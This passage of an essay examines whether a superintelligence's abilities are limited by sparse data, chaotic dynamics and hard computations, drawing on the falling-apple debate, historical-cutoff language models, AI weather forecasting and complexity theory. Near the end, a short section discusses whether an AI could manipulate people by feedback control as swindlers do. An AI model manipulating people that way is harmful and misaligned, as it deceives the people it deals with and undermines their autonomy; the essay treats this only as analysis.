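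Even the ideal is weak when data is scarce, because the simplicity of a law, like the length of a program, depends on the programming language. Translating between languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. That difference stops mattering as evidence accumulates, but after three frames it may still matter a great deal. Genewein and colleagues suggest that collecting more data may be the remedy, but the webcam example doesn't allow for more data.

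### What three frames of an apple contain

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal wrote a reply to Yudkowsky that takes the stronger reading of his claim. The reply grants that a first image rules out a vast number of possible worlds, and that from two or three more a superintelligence might infer that solid objects exist, occupy three dimensions and can accelerate. It argues that the returns then shrink quickly, because anyone could predict roughly what the two-thousandth frame of a falling apple will look like from the first twenty.

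Too many laws fit what the camera records. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, objects might have a hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them down, or they might accelerate unless something stops them. Even a learner that guessed that masses attract each other would not know whether the force falls with the square or the cube of the distance.

Three frames of a falling apple would give the learner no reason to prefer Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity to "things fall with constant acceleration", which needs a shorter program. At 30 frames a second, three frames span a fifteenth of a second, in which an apple dropped from rest falls about two centimetres. Three positions are just enough to calculate an acceleration, but not to check that it is constant. According to Newton, gravity grows slightly stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre,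 but over two centimetres this shifts the apple by only about 25 trillionths of a metre, less than the width of an atom. Einstein's correction to Newton is smaller still. An ordinary webcam could detect neither effect, because each pixel covers about two millimetres if the picture is two metres tall.

Newton's law also implies that two apples attract each other, and titotal asks whether a camera could detect that. Take two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. The force between them is

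*F* = *Gm*²/*d*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²)/0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing by the mass of one apple gives its acceleration. titotal's post leaves out this division, which makes the later figures wrong too.

| Two apples alone in a vacuum, starting at rest | titotal's post | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Force on each | 2 × 10⁻¹² N | 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N |
| Acceleration of each | 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² | 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s² |
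| Distance each moves in 10 seconds | 0.1 nanometres | 1.3 nanometres |
| Time until they meet | 5 days | about 30 hours |

The argument still holds comfortably after the correction. The apples move only about a millionth of a pixel in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with roughly seven billion times the force of the apples' attraction to each other. Averaging over more video would not remove the breeze's effect, because two apples side by side change the flow of air between them and might drift together for that reason. A video of two apples falling in parallel even looks like evidence against attraction. To reconcile it with Newton's law of gravitation, the learner has to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in view lies out of shot.

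Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between two balls in the 1790s. He needed a lead ball of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, an arrangement that would not appear in a video by chance. Evidence that distinguishes Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's was even harder to get. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Astronomers detected the first effect through long records of precise observation and the second by photographing stars during an eclipse.

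titotal ends with a trick. The apple and the grass pictured in the post are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Since an artist's rendering and a real photograph can look the same, a careful learner has to take both possibilities seriously.

But one of titotal's rival explanations, that the camera might be aboard a spaceship accelerating steadily upwards, supports Yudkowsky more than titotal acknowledges. No video of falling apples could rule it out, and Einstein's route to general relativity began with this equivalence between gravity and acceleration. A sufficiently imaginative mind could discover the equivalence from a falling apple, but Einstein needed about eight more years and a great deal of other people's physics to get from there to the full theory.

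### What Einstein had to go on

General relativity is a good test case because the data did not force anyone to invent it. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, bases this argument on how well Newton's theory fit the data. Experimenters had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally. Mercury's orbit was the only known anomaly, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that looked only for errors to reduce would have found almost none. Einstein was troubled instead by the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acted instantly at a distance, and the newer physics of electromagnetism, which worked through fields.

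This history partly supports Yudkowsky. Astronomers had data showing the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century before anyone explained it correctly, so existing records can contain evidence that nobody knows how to interpret. Einstein also took longer than he had to. By 1913 his friend Marcel Grossmann had found a quantity very close to the one in the final equations, but the two rejected it because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravity. A better mind might have avoided this mistake, which delayed the theory by about two years.

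Einstein developed general relativity from a large body of existing data and theory: James Clerk Maxwell's equations, the failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, his own special relativity and Riemann's geometry. Much of that knowledge came from generations of people working with magnets, mirrors, pendulums and telescopes. Only the last step relied on few new observations.

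Zahavy also argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of that last step, the jump to new axioms, although they could plausibly derive the theory if given Einstein's assumptions. The claim is about one kind of AI, not every possible mind, and researchers can begin to test it.

### Models that stop before Einstein

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. In his view, an AI that passed would be a true artificial general intelligence.

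The model has to be trained from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports, telling a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove what it knows. Recall can easily be mistaken for insight. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a 20-billion-parameter model could tell which of two competing accounts was a reinterpretation of existing theory. The model chose correctly 87 per cent of the time with the original names, but only 48 per cent of the time, no better than chance, when the experimenters renamed everything. After the renaming, it still succeeded only on relativity, because it could recognise the theory's famous square root from the algebra alone.

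Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made an early attempt at a historical test with Machina Mirabilis, a language model trained on text from before 1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), written for China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes the method and results. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked it to explain them. It once answered that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Mostly, though, it failed to connect the phenomena and produced sentences that sounded like old physics books. Hla also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, so the prompt contained part of the answer to general relativity.

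Benchmark scores put this failure in perspective. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compares historical models, including Hla's, listed as GPT-1900, on multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
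| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

A model that does no better than chance on the harder school questions was never likely to invent quantum mechanics, so its failure is almost no evidence about what a superintelligence could infer. Hla's models also have little training text and a short working context. *GPT-1905* (mhla), the model card for a sibling with a slightly later cutoff, lists about 40 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of one) and a context of 2,048 tokens, which is a few pages at most and would barely hold Einstein's argument.

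In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, Talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They tested whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from a few examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a very small discovery, but Talkie could not have memorised it from any book published before 1931. All its correct programs were about that simple.

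The main difficulty with these models is leakage of later knowledge into the training text. A library may file a modern edition under its original date, or a later editor may add an introduction to an old book. Talkie has learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and something about the United Nations and the division of Germany. If a historical model appeared to discover relativity, people would suspect that its training text had included the theory. Luo and colleagues filtered their text more strictly, stripping out library stamps, web addresses and editorial credits, but they still say that removing all leakage is hard.

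Errors made by the software that reads scanned pages are a further handicap. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from this software's output as from human transcriptions, and about 70 per cent as efficiently after simple cleaning. They estimate that more than a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but a 1911 cutoff would leave less. Unless developers find ways for models to learn much more from each page, there may not be enough old text to train one strong enough for a fair attempt at Hassabis's test.

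### Physics that nobody has written down

Researchers can avoid both leakage and weak models by inventing the physics. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) described worlds with different laws to three leading models of the time, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one world, force is proportional to speed rather than acceleration, so a block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops the instant they let go. The models read twelve such observations in everyday language, then had to infer the rules, restate them precisely, make numerical predictions about new situations and review their own work. Zhang banned words such as "acceleration" and "mass" to make it harder for the models to borrow from textbooks.

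Each model tried each world five times. Six of the 15 attempts passed in the force-and-speed world, as did six of 15 in a world that followed Aristotle's physics. None passed in "Decay World", where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1 per cent a second. There the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often computed the wrong amount because they reverted to ordinary physics. When an attempt contained an error, the model failed to catch it in its own review at least two thirds of the time.

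The pass rates understate what the models inferred. In the force-and-speed world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions in all five attempts, but failed three of them only because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Without the requirement for a concise, well-organised list, nine of the 15 attempts would have passed. Gemini went wrong in four attempts by reading Newton's law into observations that contradicted it. Its prior knowledge led it to strongly expect a law that didn't hold in that world. The figures are rough because each model had only five attempts, and results about particular models go out of date quickly.

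A system can fail to find a law even when it has plentiful data with a clear signal. 张 also describes work by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's law of gravity exactly. The model learned the orbits but seemed to use a different wrong law of gravity for each planetary system. Unlike in titotal's webcam example, the limit here was the model rather than the evidence, so a superintelligence might well do better.

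*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) considers an AI that passes such tests, rediscovering known theories and finding simple laws in artificial worlds, but produces no comparable advance in real physics. The obstacle might then be that the remaining laws are too complex, or that nobody can yet do the experiments to test them.

### Finding a place from a photograph of almost nothing

Intelligence can extract far more from an image than most people would think possible. In the game GeoGuessr, players see a street-level photograph and guess where it was taken. In 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander gave OpenAI's model o3 much harder pictures, after removing the hidden location data (*Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Astral Codex Ten). One showed a flat, featureless plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico, and o3 named the right region. Another showed rocks on a mountain trail with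 the flag of an imaginary country. o3 correctly answered that it was in Nepal, just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take eight kilometres.

Some people can do similar things. Trevor Rainbolt, a GeoGuessr champion, has identified Indonesia from a photograph of blue sky and Jordan from a patch of pavement. In *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, expertium argues from such feats that if a human can already do what looks impossible, a superintelligence will surprise people far more. This is a good reason not to declare a task impossible after a minute's thought. But Rainbolt's clips may be the best of many attempts, and he has said that one of these guesses was basically luck.

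o3 also failed in instructive ways. It placed a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest, and a photograph of the whole house in Minnesota. Readers' tests, collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, were mixed. o3 found a resort in Costa Rica exactly but put a scene in Illinois in Japan, and it did best at places that tourists photograph often. Compared with experts it was good but not unearthly. Willison, in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, describes a five-round match against Sam Patterson, a strong player, which o3 won narrowly although Patterson had the better guess in three rounds.

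Locating a photograph takes less inference than it seems to. The Earth's land would hold about 740,000 circles with a radius of eight kilometres, so picking the right one takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, and fewer for anyone who knows where people tend to take pictures. A player is choosing among known places, and needs only to have seen enough of them to know which soils, plants and skies go together. o3 had that knowledge from its training. Alexander's photograph of brown river water shows how a little extra information can help. o3 ranked the Mekong, the right answer, fourth, partly because dams have recently changed the river's colour. When told that the picture dated from 2008, it put the Mekong first.

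The falling apple differs from the Nepalese rocks on both counts. The webcam learner has no known worlds to compare with its own, and the difference between Newton's and Einstein's theories can't be detected in the pixels. More intelligence could make up for some of the missing knowledge by generating hypotheses, as Riemann did with geometry, but it cannot recover a signal that the camera never recorded.

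A real superintelligence would start from a position much closer to o3's, since it could read nearly everything people have written and measured. titotal agrees that such an AI could do science far faster than people with the same information. If existing records already contain the signal, as they did for Mercury, thought alone might be enough. If they don't, somebody has to build an instrument and wait for the result, which might take days for a torsion balance and years for a trial on patients. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, even a forecaster who knows the laws exactly needs fresh measurements.

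## Weather forecasts and the limits of prediction

Weather forecasting tests premise 3 in a different way, because a superintelligent forecaster would have few laws left to discover. Physicists wrote down the equations for the flow of air in the nineteenth century. But forecasters don't know the exact current state of the air, and small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If this happens to every forecaster, however intelligent, then there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can predict the weather.

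### Chaos in one formula

A system is chaotic if small differences between two starting states grow roughly exponentially. Suppose that errors double every *d* days, that the forecaster's measurements start with an error *e*, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*. The useful length of the forecast is then roughly

*T* ≈ *d* log₂(*E*/*e*),

where the logarithm counts how many times the error can double before it is too large. For example, if a forecaster knows the temperature to within half a degree and can tolerate an error of four degrees, the error can double three times. With a doubling time of two days, the forecast is useful for six days.

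If measurements were a thousand times better, their errors could double about ten more times, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the forecast would lengthen by about 20 days. Each additional 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement, so a gain of 40 days would take measurements a million times better than the original ones.

The forecaster's intelligence is not a variable in the formula, but it can help indirectly. A more intelligent forecaster could lower *e* by extracting more information from the existing observations, or could correct mistakes in the forecasting model, which add their own errors. Even a perfect forecaster with a perfect model would still start with an error of *e*.

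According to this formula, good enough instruments could extend a forecast as far ahead as anyone liked. That is true of the three simple equations with which Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, made chaos famous in 1963, but he came to believe that it is not true of the atmosphere.

### Why smaller errors grow faster

The phrase "butterfly effect" comes from a 1972 talk in which Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Palmer (2024) explains in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* that the talk drew on a paper Lorenz had published in 1969 about fluids that move at many scales at once. Errors in the position and strength of a storm system a thousand kilometres across double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. All these motions push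 on one another, so an error in an eddy eventually becomes an error in the storm.

Palmer gives a simple example. A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose that the observations are perfect and the model can forecast storms seven days ahead. A bigger computer then allows boxes half as wide. If errors at the newly included scale grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days, and the next halving adds less than two. However often the boxes shrink, the forecast never gets beyond

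7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

The ratio of one half is only an illustration, but the real one can be estimated from how the wind's energy varies with scale. Let the energy at a given scale be proportional to *k*⁻ᵖ, where *k* is the number of waves that fit into a given distance. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a lecture from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, assumes that an error takes a time proportional to *k*^((*p*−3)/2) to spread from one scale to motions twice as large. Each halving of scale therefore multiplies the time by 2^((*p*−3)/2). If *p* is 3, this factor is 1, so every scale adds the same amount of time and the sum has no limit. If *p* is 5/3, the factor is about 0.63 and the sum converges. With this factor, Palmer's series would give about 19 days instead of 14.

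Selz and Craig note in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that the atmosphere's energy spectrum has a slope of about 3 for large weather systems and about 5/3 at scales below roughly 400 kilometres. It is therefore the smaller motions that would make the limit finite.

This is a physical argument, not a theorem. Palmer wrote that nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, have a finite limit of this kind. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main criticism of Lorenz's model was that it used an equation for two-dimensional flow while he emphasised results for a spectrum with a slope of 5/3. In practice, small-scale errors may also matter less than large-scale ones. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that in simulations of two winter storms, most of the initial error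 was already at the largest scales, so it did not have to grow from the smallest.

### Where the two weeks came from

The rule that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, according to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), though people often credit it to Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the global atmosphere, and extrapolated to a limit of about two weeks. The memoir *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* (the US National Center for Atmospheric Research) describes early results that another group showed Charney. That group ran its model twice, once with a small disturbance added, and the difference between the runs seemed to peak after about three weeks.

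Better measurements could extend Charney's two-week limit. If errors double every five days, two weeks is just under three doublings, and by the formula, halving the starting error would have added another five days. Lorenz's 1969 argument is much more pessimistic because it implies that better measurements eventually stop helping.

In *Climatic Predictability* (1975), Lorenz roughly estimated that motions too small to observe would, within a day or so, cause errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind in the large-scale weather, even if observers knew the large-scale state perfectly at the start. Those errors would then double every three days, and the temperature error would reach about eight degrees after another nine days if their growth did not slow. Lorenz concluded that day-to-day forecasts seemed to have an absolute limit of "a few weeks".

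Later estimates mostly fall between two and three weeks. The first four in this table come from the review by Vonich and Hakim, and the last from Selz and Craig.

| Method | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Error doubling time in an early global model (1966) | about 2 weeks |
| Averages over many forecasts (2015) | about 23 days |
| Nearly identical runs of models detailed enough to simulate storm clouds (2018–2020) | 17 days in middle latitudes, more than 20 in the tropics |
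| Present starting errors reduced tenfold, middle latitudes (2019) | about 15 days |
| Starting errors reduced by up to a thousandfold in a conventional model (2026) | 12–13 days |

The estimates differ partly because researchers define a useless forecast differently. Selz and Craig counted a forecast as useless once the energy of the differences between forecasts reached a quarter of its final level, a threshold they call arbitrary. How the length of a useful forecast changed with the starting error therefore matters more than the exact length. As they reduced the starting error to a tenth of its present size, the useful forecast lengthened steadily, as the formula predicts. Further reductions brought smaller gains.

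So forecasts can still improve, and they have been improving. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, Lorenz analysed 100 days of ECMWF forecasts and estimated that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time. The US National Hurricane Center's average error in predicting a storm's position three days ahead is now less than half what it was in 1990. Such gains are consistent with a limit of two or three weeks, because three days is well within it.

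### Chaos as a ceiling on superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, apply this reasoning to AI. They define superintelligence as something with arbitrarily great cognitive ability and computing power that still obeys the laws of physics. If such a mind can't do something, no weaker one can either.

They argue that every prediction starts with some uncertainty. Instruments have finite precision, calculations round their numbers, outside forces disturb the system, and at small scales heat and quantum effects add randomness. A forecaster can reduce this uncertainty but not eliminate it. In a chaotic system, the remaining uncertainty grows until the forecast is useless, so there is a limit to prediction that no intelligence can overcome. They add that intelligence becomes much less useful when it cannot improve the predictions that plans depend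 on.

Heninger (2023) illustrates the point with pinball. Each time the ball bounces off a disk on the table, the uncertainty in its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of about 240 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of a disk. Nobody can predict where the ball will be by then, because nobody can launch it with atomic precision.

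The argument about prediction is sound, and it goes further than the earlier point about learning from sparse data. A better instrument could have given the webcam learner the signal it lacked, but if Lorenz was right, better instruments eventually stop improving weather forecasts. It is much less clear whether a limit on prediction also limits what an AI can achieve. AI has, however, provided new evidence about where the limit on weather forecasts lies.

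### A month of skill, with hindsight

A conventional forecasting model solves the equations of the atmosphere step by step, while an AI weather model learns from about forty years of reconstructed past weather. The AI model takes the state of the global atmosphere, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and repeats the process on its own output. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models have beaten the best conventional ones at ranges of up to ten days and run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster.

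These models also make a new kind of experiment practical. Because they are neural networks, researchers can calculate how each number in the starting state affects the forecast error many days later, then adjust the numbers to reduce it. Vonich and Hakim did this with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, on a grid with cells about 110 kilometres wide. They started each forecast from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather, and compared it with the ERA5 data for the following days. Then they changed the starting state slightly to bring the forecast closer to those data and ran it again. They repeated this many times, first matching two days of weather and then progressively longer periods. Each starting state contained roughly ten million adjustable numbers.

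The researchers adjusted the starting states of 732 forecasts, for midnight and noon on every day of 2020, to match the following 14 days of weather. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86 per cent less squared error than forecasts from the original ERA5 states, and even the least successful adjustment cut the error by 77 per cent. For 61 of the start times, the researchers used more precise arithmetic and matched 32 days of weather. These forecasts still showed detectable skill at 33 days. They remained useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard, which is a correlation of 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal weather.

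Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the weather that came afterwards to find the starting states. They also tested a correction of the kind a forecaster could make in advance, applying the average of all 732 adjustments to every starting state. This reduced the error by only 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from changes specific to each date, which depended on hindsight.

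Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that finding such states in real time is an unsolved problem, and they claim only that the states exist. If a starting state that differs from the original by about the typical measurement error leads to a month of skilful forecasts of the real weather, then perhaps the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least that long. On this view, small-scale errors affect the large scales only weakly.

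An adjustment can improve a forecast without making the starting state more accurate, by offsetting errors that GraphCast makes later. To check for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. Its improvement peaked at 21 per cent on day four, when GraphCast's was 62 per cent, and some of its forecasts got worse. Pangu-Weather could use only part of each adjusted state, which put it at some disadvantage, but the result still suggests that much of the adjustment was specific to GraphCast.

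*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), their November follow-up, shows the same problem more clearly. They left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast's internal numbers to fit each stretch of weather. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state had, so a large improvement doesn't reveal whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' average improvements shrank from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. This is a promising way to find real errors in the measurements, but it still requires knowing the weather that followed.

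### Forecasting well without the butterfly

The AI models don't reproduce the process that is supposed to limit how predictable the atmosphere is, which is another reason to doubt that GraphCast can settle where that limit lies.

Selz and Craig started several forecasts from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In their most detailed conventional model, the energy of the differences grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, mostly in areas of rain and storms. None of the six AI models they tested consistently reproduced this growth. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no rapid early growth. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some, but it vanished when the researchers ran them on ordinary processors instead of graphics chips, so it was numerical noise. Selz and Craig conclude that conventional models are more reliable on how fast small differences grow, and they cite earlier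 work by Vonich and Hakim as the alternative view.

In September 2026 Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that generate many possible forecasts instead of one. Errors spread from small scales to large ones in all four, but the models did poorly at reproducing the fast early growth of small errors. The evidence for this last point is limited, because the researchers used a single start date and, at a scale of 400 kilometres, three of the models began with errors already about as large as they could get. Only NeuralGCM's ensemble version had much room for its errors to grow at that scale, and they did not grow.

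In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that some models forecast well and lack the butterfly effect for the same reason, which is that their training data leave out small, fast motions. The models learn the average effect of these motions on large-scale weather without tracking them individually, and so avoid their rapidly growing errors.

They tested this first on a toy atmosphere, also invented by Lorenz, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different selections of the data. The networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast well but showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on all the data behaved much more like the toy atmosphere, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

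Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested Pangu-Weather, whose developers had trained separate versions to step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, much as they do in a conventional model, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the 1-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover a day, and each step can add an error. They also found that the 1-hour version produced small-scale variations that hardly exist in ERA5. The toy atmosphere is better evidence because there they could also add the fast variables without changing the length of the step.

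Neural networks trained on forty years of data can forecast the weather a week or more ahead, although Lorenz and others had doubted that forecasts learned from data could work. One estimate, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite, was that they would require about 10³⁰ years of data. The estimate applies only to forecasting by searching past records for a day almost identical to today and predicting that the same weather will follow, though people had taken it as a limit on any forecast learned from data. That method needs so much data because the whole atmosphere hardly ever repeats itself that closely. Neural networks don't need such a match, because they learn a general rule for how one state leads to the next and can apply what they learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

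This way of learning works poorly for rare events. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that AI models fail to forecast "grey swans", extreme events with no precedent in their training data. These are often the events people most need to know about.

### Predicting events, predicting odds and taking control

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict a single event in detail. A superintelligence asked whether it will rain in Leeds on the afternoon of 14 June next year could do little better than consult the records of past Junes. If the usual view of the atmosphere is right, more intelligence would not remove this limit, and better instruments would not extend detailed forecasts beyond a few weeks.

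Forecasters can estimate the average June rainfall in Leeds years ahead, because it doesn't depend on individual small disturbances as the weather on a given day does. Lorenz distinguished between two kinds of climate prediction. The first is predicting what will happen next, such as whether the coming winter will be colder than normal. The answer may depend on slowly changing conditions such as sea surface temperature, so some skill is possible well beyond the range of daily forecasts. The second is predicting how the climate would respond to a change, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air, which doesn't require a forecast for any particular day.

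Chaos can also limit statistical predictions, though less directly. Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Lorenz likewise thought that long-term averages could not be predictable indefinitely. But a superintelligence might have much room to improve statistical predictions, because it could discover patterns that people have missed.

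Probabilities are useful even for single events. Forecasters typically run a model about 50 times from slightly different starting states and count how often each outcome occurs. Palmer describes how relief agencies set a threshold in advance and send food, medicine and shelter before a disaster strikes, once its forecast probability passes that threshold. A flood may still not come, but it is likely enough to justify the cost of the aid.

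The argument from chaos to weak superintelligence runs into trouble because control doesn't always require long-range prediction. Expert pinball players can't predict a dozen bounces, but as Heninger himself observes, they catch the ball on the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it to them, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. In the replies to the forum version of his essay, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can go for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by tiredness.

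Another reply there explains that this works because fast reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can partly substitute for one another. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but a fast control system measures and corrects it before small deviations become large. The controller needs to predict only as far as its next correction. The mathematician John von Neumann supposedly expressed the idea as "What we cannot predict, we shall control", a line quoted in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*.

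Some critics argue that chaos makes a system easier to steer. One reader, commenting on the forum version of Heninger and Johnson's essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, says that someone who knows a chaotic system's state and dynamics can steer it with arbitrarily weak pushes. This is right in principle, but that knowledge is hard to get. If small differences double every two days, a small push grows 32-fold in ten days, and so does every error in the controller's knowledge of the starting state. If the push is smaller than those errors, the controller can't predict its effect. Another commenter adds that the controller must keep steering, because a chaotic system soon leaves its intended course once the controller loses contact with it.

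Controlling the weather would therefore be much harder than controlling pinball. A mature hurricane releases heat at about 600 terawatts, roughly thirty times humanity's rate of energy use, so overpowering one is not feasible. A controller would instead have to measure the atmosphere far better than anyone does now, push the air at well-chosen places, and keep doing both for days. No known law of physics forbids that, but intelligence alone would not be enough, because the work would also take a huge network of instruments and machines.

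People usually deal with the weather by building roofs and drains that cope with whatever comes, without predicting it far ahead or controlling it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if being unable to predict chaotic systems made planning useless, humans could not plan either. Showing that a superintelligence could plan little better than people would require showing that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, and the argument from chaos does not show this.

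The same distinction applies to predicting people. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour impossible to predict, which might make people harder for an AI to manipulate. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls the strong version of this claim, that nobody can predict a person's behaviour far ahead, "clearly false". It may well be impossible to predict exactly what a person will say next Thursday, but swindlers don't need to. They can talk to the victim, watch the reaction and adjust. This is control by feedback, and people of ordinary intelligence already do it successfully.

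## Hard computations, open theorems and ciphers

Mathematics, unlike weather control, takes little besides thought and computing power, since proving a theorem requires no observations or clinical trials. If intelligence alone can achieve whatever physics permits, it should succeed here. But some problems may have no fast method of solution, in which case no amount of intelligence could find one. Such problems test premise 2, that the right knowledge is enough.

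### A question that no program can answer

Some problems have no general method of solution, fast or slow. The best-known is the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved by contradiction in 1936 that no program can do this. The same problem defeats the ideal learner described earlier.

Suppose a program, H, could always tell whether a given program would stop on a given input. H could then be used to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and runs H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D receives its own text, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about at least one program.

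The proof holds no matter who wrote H, so it applies to a superintelligence too. But it rules out only a method that works for every program. Many programs are easy to judge, and for others the answer depends on a particular piece of mathematics. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will stop only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a proof of the conjecture would show that the program never stops. Engineers can also avoid the problem by writing programs in a restricted style that guarantees they stop. The halting problem therefore seldom prevents anyone from developing a technology.

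### What a million times more computing buys

A more common obstacle is a method that works but takes too long. Computer scientists classify problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, *n*. Problems in the class P can be solved in a number of steps no greater than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one as quickly.

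The standard example of a problem in NP is 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is satisfied. Each condition, or clause, involves three variables, as in "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking one assignment is quick, but there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed that a fast method for problems of this kind would give a fast method for every problem in NP, including many in scheduling and circuit design. Computer scientists call such problems NP-complete. Most believe that no fast method exists for them (P ≠ NP), but nobody had published a proof by late November 2026.

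If a method takes 2ⁿ steps to solve a problem with n variables, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second can handle 76 variables in a day. A computer a million times faster could handle only 96, because a million is about 2²⁰.

| Steps the method takes | Largest case in a day | With a million times more computing |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 290 billion | 290 trillion |
| *n*³ | 44 million | 4.4 billion |
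| 1.307ⁿ | 197 | 248 |
| 2ⁿ | 76 | 96 |

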